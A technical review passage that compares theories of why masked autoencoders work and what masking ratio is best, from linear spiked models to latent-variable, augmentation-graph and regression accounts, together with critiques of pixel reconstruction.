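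Under these assumptions, some finite *α* is enough for masking to work. Above it, with probability approaching 1, all weights that minimise the masked loss have at least a fixed positive similarity to *u*. By contrast, PCA's similarity to *u* shrinks to zero at every *α* if the noise variances have no upper limit. The more coordinates there are, the noisier the noisiest one is, and eventually it has more variance than the data has along *u*. PCA also fails when the variances have an upper limit *γ*₊, provided that

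$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\gamma_+ - \gamma}\right] < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\gamma^2}{(\gamma_+ - \gamma)^2}\right] = \infty$$

The first condition keeps the signal too weak to stand out above the noisiest coordinates. The second is a technical condition on how the variances thin out near the limit.

The guarantee is very weak. In one of the paper's examples, with *β* = 1, noise variances between 0.25 and 2.5, and half the coordinates masked, the proof requires 30,000 samples per coordinate and guarantees a squared similarity of at least 1/3,072. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, that would be about 4.5 billion images. The true requirement is probably far lower. The replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, gives a threshold below 1.3 samples per coordinate for the same noise at 75% masking, and simulations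 with 2,000 coordinates agree closely with its predictions. The theorem also applies to the minimum of the loss and does not show that training reaches it.

Masking has no advantage in this model when every coordinate is equally noisy. PCA and masked prediction then both start to find the feature at *α* = 1/*β*², and above that point the formula for their squared similarity to *u* is the same:

$$\theta^2 = \frac{\alpha\beta^2 - 1}{\alpha\beta^2 + \beta}$$

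With *β* = 1 and eight samples per coordinate, the formula gives 7/9 for both, and it does not include the masking ratio. PCA can still find the feature when noise is unequal, given enough samples, if a fixed share of the coordinates has exactly the highest noise level.

Other methods can also deal with unequal noise. In the simulations, masked prediction did better than two variants of PCA that discard or re-estimate the diagonal of the covariance matrix. A third variant, which first rescales each coordinate by its estimated noise, generally did better than masking. Masking therefore corrects a specific flaw in ordinary reconstruction, but these results don't show that it is needed to find the feature. Making the unmasked autoencoder nonlinear did not correct the flaw with any of the three common activation functions tested.

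An earlier analysis suggests that the correction does not require heavy masking. *A Random Matrix Theory of Masked Self-Supervised Regression* (2026) studies models that predict each coordinate from all the others, which is equivalent to hiding one coordinate at a time. Medina Moreira and colleagues credit this work with establishing that masked prediction can recover hidden structure through correlations. The 2026 paper also found that these models had lower prediction error than PCA on some kinds of structured data.

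### How much the ratio matters in the model

The masked reward is highest for the same direction at every ratio strictly between 0 and 1, because *ρ*(1 − *ρ*) multiplies all of it equally. The penalty in the loss has the same factor, so changing the ratio rescales the whole loss without moving its minimum. The factor's peak at 50% therefore does not make 50% the best ratio. The peak also arises partly because Medina Moreira and colleagues sum the errors on hidden coordinates. Averaging them, as MAE does, leaves a factor of 1 − *ρ*, which has no peak at 50%.

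The penalty does depend on the ratio in another way. Let *s* be the variance along *r* that comes from the shared feature, *g* the variance that comes from noise, and *Q* the squared size of the weights. With many coordinates and unlimited data, and leaving out a constant, the formulas in the paper's appendix reduce to

$$L = \rho(1-\rho)\Big[-2Qs + Q^2\big(g + (1-\rho)s\big)\Big]$$

The term (1 − *ρ*)*s* appears because masking reduces the signal's variance more than the noise's. When only a quarter of the coordinates are visible, the learner's weighted sum has a quarter of its usual signal, and so a sixteenth of the signal variance, but a quarter of the noise variance. Noise then makes up more of the penalty, so training favours cleaner coordinates more strongly.

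A simple case gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose half the coordinates have noise variance 0.25, half have 1.75, and *β* = 1. PCA can find the feature here, but it relies too much on the noisy coordinates. Minimising each loss with unlimited data, and then classifying samples by the learned feature, gives these results:

| Training task | Weight on clean coordinates, relative to noisy ones | Classification accuracy |
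|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct everything | 0.3 | 69.3% |
| 15% masked | 1.9 | 78.8% |
| 50% masked | 2.3 | 79.4% |
| 75% masked | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| 90% masked | 3.1 | 80.5% |
| Best possible weights | 7.0 | 81.4% |

Raising the masking ratio from zero to 15% adds 9.5 points, while raising it from 15% to 90% adds 1.7. In this model, predicting hidden values matters more than how many are hidden. Heavier masking still helps a little, and the benefit keeps growing past 75%, so there is no reason in this model to stop there.

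The ratio can matter more when data is scarce. For weak signals and fresh masks, the number of samples needed to start finding the feature does not depend on the ratio. For stronger signals, the replica calculation predicts that the learner favours cleaner coordinates from the start only if

$$\rho > \frac{\beta + \kappa_2}{\beta + 2\kappa_2}$$

where *κ*₂ is the mean square of the noise variances. With *β* = 1.5 and *κ*₂ = 1.45, the boundary is at 67% masking, where the learner needs 0.64 samples per coordinate. At 95% masking it needs between 0.44 and 0.55, depending on how the noise is distributed, which is 15% to 32% less. This is a real argument for heavy masking, but again it does not single out 75%. Reusing a few fixed masks adds a cost that is lowest near 50%, which pulls the other way.

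Masking itself also produces a large gain in real networks. Medina Moreira and colleagues pre-trained ViT-Base on 100 ImageNet classes without random cropping or flipping, then measured top-five accuracy with linear probing. Accuracy was 39.0% after ordinary reconstruction, even with training stopped at the best point, and 51.2% after masking 75% with one fixed mask per image. Changing the masks during training raised accuracy further.

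That experiment cannot show whether light masking would have done as well. The 19-point rise in linear probing accuracy in the 2021 sweep by Kaiming He and colleagues suggests that it would not. That rise is also far larger than the effect of the ratio in the table above, so photographs must have some property, missing from the spiked model, that makes the ratio matter more.

### Counting the visible pixels as well

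A different linear model gives the ratio a larger role. Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, let the autoencoder learn several features at once, with separate weights for the encoder and decoder, and hid coordinates in patches. They also scored the reconstruction on all pixels, including the visible ones. Let *X* be the data with one image per row, *A* the encoder, *B* the decoder and *m* the masking ratio. The loss, averaged over masks, is

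$$\ell_m = \lVert X - (1-m)XAB\rVert^2 + m(1-m)\,\lVert GAB\rVert^2$$

The first term is ordinary reconstruction, except that the autoencoder's output is multiplied by 1 − *m*. The second term discourages the autoencoder from relying on pixels within the same patch. The matrix *G* satisfies *G*ᵀ*G* = *D*, where *D* is *X*ᵀ*X* with every entry that links two different patches set to zero.

Bisulco and colleagues found the exact minimum. For *k* features, the decoder uses the top *k* eigenvectors of

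$$X^\top X\,V^{-1}X^\top X, \qquad V = (1-m)X^\top X + m D$$

This reduces to PCA when nothing is masked. It also reduces to PCA at any masking ratio if pixels in different patches are uncorrelated, because the visible patches then don't help predict the hidden ones.

In the three-coordinate example, with each coordinate as its own patch, the formula gives the shared direction a score of 6.25/(2.5 − *m*) and the third coordinate a score of 5 at every ratio. At 75% masking the shared direction scores only 3.6. The autoencoder still learns the noisy third coordinate because copying it whenever it is visible removes a lot of error. If the third coordinate had variance 3 instead of 5, the shared direction would score higher once masking passed 42%, which means that in this model the masking ratio can determine which feature the autoencoder learns.

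MAE's loss, like that of Medina Moreira and colleagues, leaves out the visible patches. This choice matters less than the example suggests, since including the visible patches lowered MAE's accuracy by only about half a point.

The patches let Bisulco and colleagues study distance, which the spiked model cannot represent. When they trained linear autoencoders on CIFAR-10, heavier masking made each pixel's reconstruction depend on pixels further away. The resulting features were also better at predicting patterns spanning larger areas. This supports the older argument that heavy masking shifts learning from local detail towards larger structures.

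The effect was much weaker in Vision Transformers. Changing the patch size clearly affected how widely the network gathered information, but changing the masking ratio had little influence. Linear probing accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed no clear trend with the ratio, and the best ratio depended on the patch size, although the highest accuracies came from small patches with heavy masking. This suggests that conclusions about the ratio from linear models may not carry over to the networks people use. It does not overturn the ImageNet sweep, because these were small networks trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

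### What the linear models leave out

The biggest gap between these models and MAE is probably that MAE has room to represent both the noise and the signal, whereas an autoencoder with a single feature can learn only one of them. With ViT-Large, MAE's encoder produces more numbers for each visible patch than the patch contains. Bisulco and colleagues list this difference among the limits of their analysis. It may also explain why scoring visible patches does so little harm in practice, since the network can copy them without losing other features.

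The spiked model also assumes that whatever the coordinates share is useful. Its noise is independent in every coordinate, and its label depends only on the shared feature. Medina Moreira and colleagues based the model on an earlier argument that the pixel variations with the most variance carry little information about classes, and they give lighting in photographs of faces as an example. But a shadow darkens many pixels at once, so masked prediction would reward learning about it. If a fourth coordinate in the earlier example also had variance 5, and a passing shadow gave it a covariance of 4 with the third, the reward for learning the shadow would be 4*ρ*(1 − *ρ*), against *ρ*(1 − *ρ*) for the feature shared by the first two coordinates. Changing the ratio would not help, because both rewards have the same factor *ρ*(1 − *ρ*). Medina Moreira and colleagues say that their examples motivate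 the model and that its noise does not reproduce the structure of those examples.

Linear models are also limited to correlations between pairs of pixels, while recognising a dog depends on how its many parts fit together. Bisulco and colleagues found that Vision Transformers use more complex relationships. In a picture of a horse, for example, the network used pixels from a person's shirt, among others, to fill in one part of the animal. The pixels that mattered varied from image to image, whereas a linear model applies the same weights to every image.

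Even a correlation between patches can be a shortcut. Bisulco and colleagues trained a linear masked autoencoder on artificial data in which each value depends directly only on its immediate neighbours. The encoder gave most weight to values at the edges of patches, because those are the most useful for guessing what lies just across the boundary. Heavy masking is supposed to prevent this blending of neighbours. The spiked model has no neighbours, so we cannot use it to learn what a network gains when masking removes them.

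## Three theories of why the best ratio is high but not extreme

In the ImageNet sweep by Kaiming He and colleagues, linear probing accuracy rose as the masking ratio increased to 75%, then fell. The spiked model cannot reproduce that peak, because in it the benefit of masking keeps growing past 75%. A theory that explains the peak must include something that improves with heavier masking and something else that eventually gets worse. Three groups have proposed such theories, and they disagree about what those two things are.

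### The information that visible and hidden parts share

*Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a model in which a hierarchy of variables generates each image. The top variables describe the content, such as a dog's breed. They influence more specific variables below them, such as the look of the dog's head, and the lowest variables produce the pixels. Only the pixels are observable, so the other variables are called latent. Each variable depends on its parents, which are the variables directly above it, and on its own random noise, which accounts for details such as texture.

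Pixels do not influence each other directly in this model, so a visible pixel helps to predict a hidden one only through a common ancestor. The paper's first theorem is that each mask has a unique smallest set of latent variables carrying all the information that the visible and hidden parts share. The second is that an encoder trained with that mask recovers this set.

The paper gives an algorithm for finding the set:

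1. Start at a hidden pixel and move up to its parents.
2. If a parent has a visible pixel somewhere below it, keep that parent and stop climbing there. Otherwise, continue to its own parents.
3. After doing this for every hidden pixel, remove any kept variable that has another kept variable on a path from it down to a visible pixel.

One example is a tree with four pixels. The root is the dog's breed, and its two children are the head and the leg. The head produces an ear pixel and a nose pixel, and the leg produces a knee pixel and a paw pixel.

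If only the ear is hidden, the algorithm moves up to the head. It keeps the head and stops because the visible nose is also below the head, so the encoder learns a low-level variable.

If both the ear and the nose are hidden, the head has no visible pixels below it. The algorithm therefore moves up to the breed, which has the visible knee and paw below it, and keeps that variable. The encoder now learns the breed, which is the top-level variable.

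If the knee is hidden too, only the paw is left. The algorithm still reaches the breed from the ear and the nose, but from the knee it reaches the leg, which has the visible paw below it, so it keeps both the breed and the leg. The leg lies on the path from the breed to the paw, so the last step removes the breed and leaves the encoder with a low-level variable again.

Running the algorithm on every possible mask gives the following results:

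| Hidden pixels | Possible masks | What the encoder recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 4 | The head or the leg, always |
| 2 of 4 | 6 | The breed in 2 cases, the head and the leg in 4 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 | The head or the leg, always |

Even at 50% masking, a random mask isolates the breed only if it happens to hide one whole branch. Kong and colleagues therefore say that high-level variables are hard to reach through random masking without prior knowledge of the structure.

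The tree shows why both extremes could be bad, but not why 75% would be better than 25%. Swapping the hidden and visible parts of this tree never changes which variable the masking leads to, so hiding one pixel leads to the same variable as hiding the other three. The paper does not derive a best ratio for photographs, which would require knowing the real hierarchy.

### What the invertibility assumptions imply

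A function is invertible if one can run it backwards without losing information. The proofs need several kinds of invertibility:

- Every step that generates the image is invertible, so a variable reveals the exact values of its parents and its noise.
- The encoder's output is part of the output of some invertible function of the visible pixels.
- The decoder is locally invertible almost everywhere. In mathematical terms, its Jacobian matrix is non-singular.
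- The encoder's and decoder's functions together form an invertible mapping, so the model loses no information about the image.

The first assumption is very strong. It means that the paw pixel alone is enough to identify the breed, by working back from the paw to the leg and from the leg to the breed. The theory therefore rules out the most obvious problem with 90% masking, which is that the dog may no longer be visible. In a real photograph, a visible patch of lawn would not identify the breed.

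The assumption also changes what "low-level" means. An encoder that recovers the leg variable also recovers the breed, because the leg variable contains the breed along with extra detail. The proof relies on this when it removes the breed in the last step of the algorithm. However, the encoder does not represent the breed separately from the detail, which would fit the finding that the masking ratio affects linear probing far more than fine-tuning. But the second theorem guarantees only a one-to-one correspondence between the learned features and the true variables. That correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated even at the ideal ratio, so the theorem does not guarantee anything about linear probing.

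The theorem's assumptions also don't match MAE's loss. The proof requires a model that reproduces the joint distribution of visible and hidden pixels, including all the plausible ways to fill in the hidden ones, whereas squared error rewards predicting the average of those possibilities. Kong and colleagues address this by treating the decoder's mask tokens and position vectors as random, although they acknowledge that these are fixed in MAE. Such randomness would not help a decoder minimise squared error. The theory is probably best read as an account of what information is available to learn, and only loosely as a proof about what MAE learns.

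### Is 90% masking like 10% masking?

The theory's distinctive claim is that very heavy masking produces features like those from very light masking. To test it, Kong and colleagues pre-trained ViT-Base on ImageNet at five masking ratios. They measured linear probing accuracy, object detection on COCO after fine-tuning, and shape bias. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its shape and texture point to different classes.

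| Masking ratio | Linear probing | COCO boxes | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 30.5 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 53.6% | 32.4 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 60.1% | 34.9 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 67.4% | 39.7 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 63.0% | 37.2 | 0.20 |

All three measures are highest at 75% and lower at 90%, as the theory predicts. The same encoders also did best at 75% on ImageNet variants such as sketches. However, the 2021 sweep had already shown a peak at 75%, and the stronger claim is not well supported. On linear probing and detection, the encoder trained at 90% beats the one trained at 50% and is far ahead of the one trained at 10%. Its shape bias is closer to the low end than the other two measures are, but is still about midway between the values for 10% and 75%.

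Shape bias also barely changes between 25% and 75% masking, while linear probing accuracy rises by almost 14 points. Greater reliance on shape therefore cannot explain most of the benefit of heavy masking.

The paper also presents reconstructions as evidence. As the masking ratio used in training rose from 10% to 75%, the reconstructions scored better on two measures of structural similarity to the original, and at 90% they scored better on pixel-level accuracy. But these scores come from reconstructing unmasked images, and MAE's loss never trains the decoder to reproduce visible patches, so it is hard to know what the scores indicate about the encoder.

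On ImageNet, fine-tuning nearly erased the gap between 50% and 75% masking, but on COCO detection the gap was 4.9 points. Kong and colleagues shortened the COCO fine-tuning to 45 passes to save computation, which may have left more of the original differences in place. Still, the COCO result is some of the better evidence that heavy masking can matter in a model people would use.

### Making different images look alike

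*How Mask Matters* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2022) compares MAE with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of one image. According to the paper, masking has a similar effect across different images.

Suppose two photographs show different cars on the same kind of road. The masks leave each car's tyres visible, and the hidden parts of the two photographs match. The network has to produce the same output from both sets of tyres, which pushes it to represent them similarly.

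The paper describes this with an augmentation graph. Each node is a view, meaning the visible part of an image under some mask. Two views *x* and *x′* are linked if the same hidden part *h* can go with both, and the strength of the link is

$$A(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\,P(x \mid h)\,P(x' \mid h)\,\big]$$

The main inequality in the paper says that a low reconstruction loss requires similar outputs for linked views. If *x* and *x⁺* are a linked pair, *f* is the network's output scaled to length 1, and *ε* is the error of the best ordinary autoencoder with the same decoder, then

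$$L_{\text{MAE}} \;\ge\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] - \varepsilon + \text{const}$$

Links are helpful between two images of the same class and harmful between images of different classes. The theory therefore depends on two quantities.

The label error is the probability that a view appears to belong to a different class from the full image:

$$\alpha = P\big[\,y(\text{view}) \neq y(\text{image})\,\big]$$

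Uncertainty about what an image shows grows as masking hides more of it. In the paper's example, a car is still recognisable with 75% of the patches hidden but barely recognisable with 95% hidden.

Connectivity is how well the links join the views together. It depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix of link strengths, after scaling for how common each view is. If the graph falls into 5,000 separate groups, 5,000 eigenvalues equal 1. An encoder with 1,000 features can account for only 1,000 of them, and the other 4,000 form a residual. Better connections between the groups shrink the residual. Zhang and colleagues argue that heavier masking improves connectivity because it removes much of what distinguishes one car from another.

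They prove that classification error is at most a weighted sum of the training loss, the label error and *ε*, plus a constant. They also prove that the training loss cannot fall below a level set by the residual. The guarantee covers a version of MAE with an extra loss term that pushes the features of unrelated images apart. A large residual weakens the guarantee, but a small one does not ensure that the loss or the classification error will be low.

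The bound is too loose to predict accuracy. The proof in the 2026 extension of this work multiplies label error by 80, so a label error of 2% adds 1.6 to the bound on an error rate that can never exceed 1.

### Two estimates of the best ratio

Zhang and colleagues estimated the best ratio directly from images. They measured the distance between masked images of the same class and divided it by the distance between masked images of different classes. This relative distance fell as the ratio rose to 70%, then increased. They describe 70% as surprisingly close to MAE's 75%.

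The measurement is hard to interpret. The paper defines the distance between two images as the average distance over every pair of patches. If the visible patches are a random sample, that average should stay roughly the same however many patches are hidden. The trend must therefore depend on some detail of the procedure, such as how it treats hidden patches, and may be weak evidence of whether the remaining patches look more alike.

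In *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced this measure with one closer to the theory. They first used a separate network to convert each patch into one of a limited set of codes, because no two patches in real photographs are identical. They then took 2,000 images from ImageNet-100, drew five masks for each, and built a graph of the resulting 10,000 views. The strength of the link between two views was the share of codes that their hidden parts had in common. To measure the label error, they counted pairs of views with different labels whose visible codes overlapped by more than 90%.

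As the masking ratio rose above 50%, the residual fell steadily and the label error generally rose. The sum of 32 times the residual and 80 times the label error was lowest at about 80% masking.

The new method is an improvement, but the result depends on choices that could easily have been different. The weights of 32 and 80 come from a chain of inequalities in the proof, and a tighter proof would give different weights and probably a different minimum. The 90% threshold and the assumed 1,000 features also affect the answer. Both estimates were made when it was already known that 75% works well, so their results of 70% and 80% are only modest support. A more convincing test would be to apply the same method, unchanged, to video and see whether it gives 90%.

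### Theorem 11 and its toy model

The 2026 paper also has a theorem about the ratio itself. In its toy model there are two classes, and each image has *K* patches. The patch at each position comes at random from a set in which a fraction *s* of the options is shared by both classes and the rest belong to one class only. A view is ambiguous if all its visible patches are shared ones, and half of the ambiguous views then count as label errors:

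$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^{(1-\rho)K}, \qquad \lambda_2 = \big(1-s^{\rho K}\big)\big(1-s^{(1-\rho)K}\big)$$

Here *ρ* is the masking ratio and *λ*₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the graph, which the paper uses as the residual. With 20 patches and 85% of the options shared, the formulas give these values:

| Masking ratio | Visible patches | Label error | *λ*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 2.7% | 0.26 |
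| 25% | 15 | 4.4% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 10 | 9.8% | 0.65 |
| 75% | 5 | 22% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 2 | 36% | 0.26 |

Under Theorem 11, if *s^K* is below 1/12, the bound on classification error first falls and then rises as the ratio increases from 50% to 100%, and its overall minimum is somewhere in between. This result is consistent with almost any high ratio, including the 75% used in practice, which Zhang and colleagues say it agrees with. However, minimising the expression in their proof puts the best ratio at about 95% or higher throughout the range that the theorem covers. In the example above, that would leave at most one visible patch.

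The toy model has a more basic problem. Its graph has only two nonzero eigenvalues, *λ*₁ = 1 and *λ*₂. The eigenvector for *λ*₁ gives a feature with the same value for every view, which is useless for classification. The eigenvector for *λ*₂ is positive for clear views of one class, negative for clear views of the other and zero for ambiguous ones, which is what a classifier needs. The theorem counts *λ*₂ as residual, which is correct only if the encoder has a single feature, and such an encoder can only guess the class. With two features, the residual is zero at every ratio, leaving only the label error, which favours light masking.

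The model also leaves out the benefit that the theory describes, which is joining separate groups within a class. Any two clear views of the same class are already linked at every ratio, so heavier masking has no such groups to join. Instead, it links the two classes to each other. Theorem 11 therefore adds little support for the idea that masking makes different cars look alike, though that idea may well be right.

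### Regression with too few samples

For the third theory, Dong and colleagues study how accurately a model can learn to predict one value from many others when it has a limited number of samples and masking hides some of the inputs. The theory does not involve objects or classes.

Suppose there are *n* samples, each with *d* input features and one target, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The target is hidden in a fraction *ρ* of the samples, and the learner trains only on those. In these samples, each input is also hidden with probability *ρ* and replaced by zero. The learner fits the data by least squares, choosing the smallest weights if several sets fit equally well. Its risk is the average squared error in predicting the noise-free target from the unmasked inputs of a new sample.

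Heavier masking thus gives the learner more training samples, because the target is hidden more often, but leaves fewer visible inputs in each sample.

In the simplest case, which the paper calls isotropic, the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Let *γ* = *d*/*n* be the number of features per sample, and *κ* the noise variance relative to the squared size of the true weights. Dividing the risk by that of a learner that always predicts zero gives

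$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\dfrac{\rho}{\gamma}+\dfrac{\rho(\rho+\kappa)}{(1-\rho)(\gamma-\rho)} & \text{if } \rho<\gamma \\[2ex] \dfrac{\gamma(\rho+\kappa)}{(1-\rho)(\rho-\gamma)} & \text{if } \rho>\gamma \end{cases}$$

A value of 1 means the learner does no better than if it had learned nothing. In the first line, 1 − *ρ*/*γ* is the part of the true weights that the learner misses because it has too few samples. The last term is the error from hidden inputs, which act as noise because they affect the target but are unavailable to the learner.

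With five features per sample and no noise, the risk is 0.97 at 25% masking, 1.01 at 50% and 1.38 at 75%. At 75%, the first part contributes 0.85 and the second 0.53. The risk is lowest at a ratio of about 28%, where it is only 3% lower than the risk from learning nothing.

Dong and colleagues conclude that masking helps because hidden and visible features depend on one another, a dependence this case leaves out. That seems right for a learner with too few samples, but the conclusion does not extend to plentiful data. With ten samples per feature, the formula gives a risk of 0.35 at 15% masking, 0.21 at 32% and 0.46 at 75%, so the learner does well even with uncorrelated inputs. These values also contradict the paper's statement that, with enough training samples, the risk only rises with the masking ratio.

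### Why correlated features create a peak

In the next case, the inputs share a common direction *v*, much like the shared feature in the spiked model. Their covariance matrix is *I* + *δvv*ᵀ, where *δ* is the strength of the correlation. The formula for the risk is long, but it simplifies when there are many features and the target depends on exactly the shared direction. With *δ* = 10, five features per sample and no noise, it gives much lower risks:

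| Masking ratio | Uncorrelated inputs | Correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.38 | 0.40 |

Performance peaks where two errors cancel out. A learner with too few samples gives the shared direction too little weight, so its predictions are too small. Masking increases the weights. If half of the inputs are hidden, the learner has to estimate the shared quantity from the other half, so it learns to give each visible input roughly twice the weight. When it later receives a complete sample, those larger weights make its predictions larger. With light masking, this increase is too small to make up for the lack of samples, and with heavy masking it is too large. The best ratio in this example is about 56%.

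A target unrelated to the shared direction gets no such help, and its risks are the same as with uncorrelated inputs. The best ratio therefore depends on which features a task needs. Dong and colleagues say that stronger features have higher best ratios, but in their formula this is true only up to a point. Raising *δ* from 10 to 50 lowers the best ratio to about 30%, because the learner then finds the shared direction easily and needs less inflation.

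If the number of features stands for the number of parameters, the theory also predicts that larger models benefit from more masking, because they are further from having enough samples. With the same correlation as in the table, the best ratio is about 37% for two features per sample, 56% for five and 75% for twenty.

### The tests on model size and task

Dong and colleagues checked these predictions on three kinds of network. The first were simple fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. The linear probing error fell with masking in networks with enough parameters, but fluctuated and then rose in those with too few.

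In the second test, on celebrity faces, the best ratio rose with the size of the convolutional network. The best ratio here is the one with the lowest error in reconstructing complete images. This error matches the risk in the theory but is a poor guide to how useful the features are. Under linear probing, each network improved suddenly once the ratio passed a threshold that depended on network size.

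The third test reused experiments by Wettig and colleagues on RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, where larger models also did best with heavier masking and the best ratio varied with the task. These results fit both predictions, but they were available before the theory, so they could not have come as a surprise.

This is decent evidence that larger networks benefit from heavier masking, but weaker evidence for the explanation. In the regression model, adding parameters means adding inputs, whereas a wider convolutional network receives the same pixels as a narrow one. A larger network might also cope better with heavy masking because it can learn more complicated relationships between distant patches.

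The effect has not shown up in MAE itself. Linear probing accuracy was highest at 75% masking for both ViT-Large in the 2021 sweep and ViT-Base in the experiments by Kong and colleagues. But Kong and colleagues tested no ratios between 50% and 75% or between 75% and 90%, so they could have missed a 10-point shift in the best ratio.

Dong and colleagues also show that linear models can produce curves similar to MAE's published ones. One randomly generated model matches the two flat stretches in the fine-tuning curve, and another from the same family matches the linear probing curve. The framework is therefore flexible enough to fit both curves, but these fits don't show that it would have predicted either, because they chose the models after the curves were published. They used the same framework to develop a method that draws a new masking ratio at random during training, but it improved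 ImageNet accuracy by only 0.03 points over a fixed 75% ratio.

### Where the theories disagree

One theory concerns the information that parts of an image share, another the similarity between images, and the third the errors of a learner with limited data, so all three effects could be present at once. But the theories predict different results in several experiments.

| Theory | What goes wrong at extreme ratios | Main prediction of its own | Result so far |
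|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variables (Kong and colleagues) | Visible and hidden parts share low-level variables | Features at 90% resemble those at 10% | Mostly contradicted by linear probing and detection |
| Augmentation graph (Zhang and colleagues) | Different classes look alike | Images and labels are enough to estimate the best ratio | 70% and 80%, both estimated after 75% was known |
| Regression risk (Dong and colleagues) | The learner overshoots, and hidden inputs add noise | The best ratio rises with model size | Supported in convolutional and text networks |

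The theories conflict most clearly over 50% masking. In the four-pixel tree, 50% is the only ratio at which the encoder can isolate the top-level variable. In the toy model behind Theorem 11, connectivity is worst at 50%, and the error bound has a second, shallower dip at some lighter ratio, so accuracy should fall somewhere between light and heavy masking before it rises again. Neither pattern appears in measured linear probing accuracy, which rises steadily from 10% masking through 50% to 75%. Both toy models are too simple for this to refute the theories behind them, but it suggests that neither explains the position of the peak.

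The effect of network size is harder to explain with the augmentation graph. The graph depends only on the images and the masks, so size can matter only through the autoencoding error and the number of features. More features would leave a smaller residual, which seems to favour lighter masking, the opposite of what happened with faces and text. The latent variable theory assumes that the network is large enough but gives size no other role.

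The augmentation graph theory predicts that the best masking ratio should be lower for telling dog breeds apart than for telling animals from vehicles, which would be easy to check. Two visible patches of fur may be enough to distinguish a dog from a car but not a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier, so label error should start to rise at a lower ratio when the classes are similar. The regression theory also allows the best ratio to vary between tasks, but there the difference depends on how strongly the relevant features correlate with the rest of the image.

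Kong and colleagues suggest a different kind of test, in which the loss leaves out hidden pixels next to visible ones while the masking ratio stays the same. They expect this to produce higher-level features because they think those pixels teach the network mostly low-level detail. They report no results for the test.

Changing the amount of data would also test the regression theory. Its formulas depend on the number of features per sample, so adding training images should lower the best ratio, just as shrinking the network should. The other two theories assume unlimited data and give no reason to expect this. The main experiments by Dong and colleagues varied network size but not the number of images. Pre-training one network on a tenth of ImageNet and on all of it, at several ratios each, would distinguish their explanation from the simpler one that larger networks are better at hard tasks.

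## The case that pixel reconstruction learns weak features at any ratio

All three theories assume that predicting pixels is a good way to learn, and concern only how many pixels to hide. Some researchers reject that assumption, arguing that most pixel variation has little to do with what an image shows, so a network that predicts pixels learns mostly the wrong things at any masking ratio. The evidence supports them fairly well when the test is a linear classifier on frozen features, but much less well after fine-tuning or when the task is to judge depth and layout.

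### Reconstruction favours the wrong variation

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) starts from PCA, which ranks patterns in the images by how much pixel variance they account for. Broad patterns, such as a bright top half and a dark bottom half, rank above fine details. An autoencoder with limited capacity keeps the highest-ranking patterns.

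To test whether those patterns help with recognition, they trained a convolutional network with labels on filtered images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Test accuracy was 45% when the images kept only the top patterns, which account for 90% of the variance, and 55% when they kept only the bottom patterns, which account for 20% (the two sets overlap).

The top patterns clearly leave out a lot of what a classifier needs. But variance falls so quickly down the ranking that the bottom set contains most of the patterns. The result therefore doesn't show that a typical low-ranking pattern is more useful than a high-ranking one.

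Balestriero and LeCun also studied a linear model that classifies and reconstructs from the same features. Let *X* hold the images, *Y* the labels, *V* the encoder, *W* the classifier and *Z* the decoder. The loss is

$$\lVert W^\top V^\top X - Y\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert Z^\top V^\top X - X\rVert^2$$

When *λ* is zero, training finds the best features for classification, and as *λ* grows, the features approach those of PCA. Classification and reconstruction agree perfectly only if the best encoder is the same for every *λ*, which never happened in practice. For images without backgrounds, the two tasks agreed closely even with only a fifth as many features as input values. They agreed less when images had backgrounds or higher resolution, or when there were more classes.

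They also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance patterns first and the rest far more slowly, and they use this to explain why MAE needs such long training. MAE's linear probing accuracy was still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, whereas He and colleagues report that MoCo v3, a contrastive method, levelled off after 300. Counting passes exaggerates the difference, though, because MAE's encoder receives only a quarter of each image per pass, while MoCo v3's receives two full crops. Over those runs, MAE's encoder received about 400 images' worth of patches per photograph and MoCo v3's about 600. On the same hardware, MAE took 31 hours and MoCo v3 took 36.

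The last complaint is that reconstruction error is a poor measure of feature quality. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. Both could reach the same reconstruction error on training and test images, while classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

That experiment also supports reconstruction, because including the useful features did not increase reconstruction error when the encoder had enough capacity. Balestriero and LeCun accept that a large enough autoencoder will learn such features by the end of training, but they object that the loss does little to make it learn them early or represent them well.

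### Masking as a partial remedy

Balestriero and LeCun see masking as one way to make reconstruction learn features that help classification. In their linear model, adding Gaussian noise of any strength to the input has no effect on classification, because it adds equal variance to every pattern and so leaves their ranking unchanged, but masking can change that ranking. They tested masks that hid from 0% to 99% of the pixels, in squares from one pixel to 4 by 4. Masking helped on CIFAR-100, where reconstruction and classification agreed poorly. On images of Arabic digits, where the two already agreed well, masking hurt classification unless it hid single pixels.

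This is better evidence against a universal best ratio than against masking. They even cite the rise in MAE's linear probing accuracy from about 50% to 74% as a sign that masking works, though the lower figure seems to come from light masking rather than no masking. Their linear model's loss also includes the visible pixels, while MAE's covers only the masked ones, so the model probably understates how much masking helps MAE.

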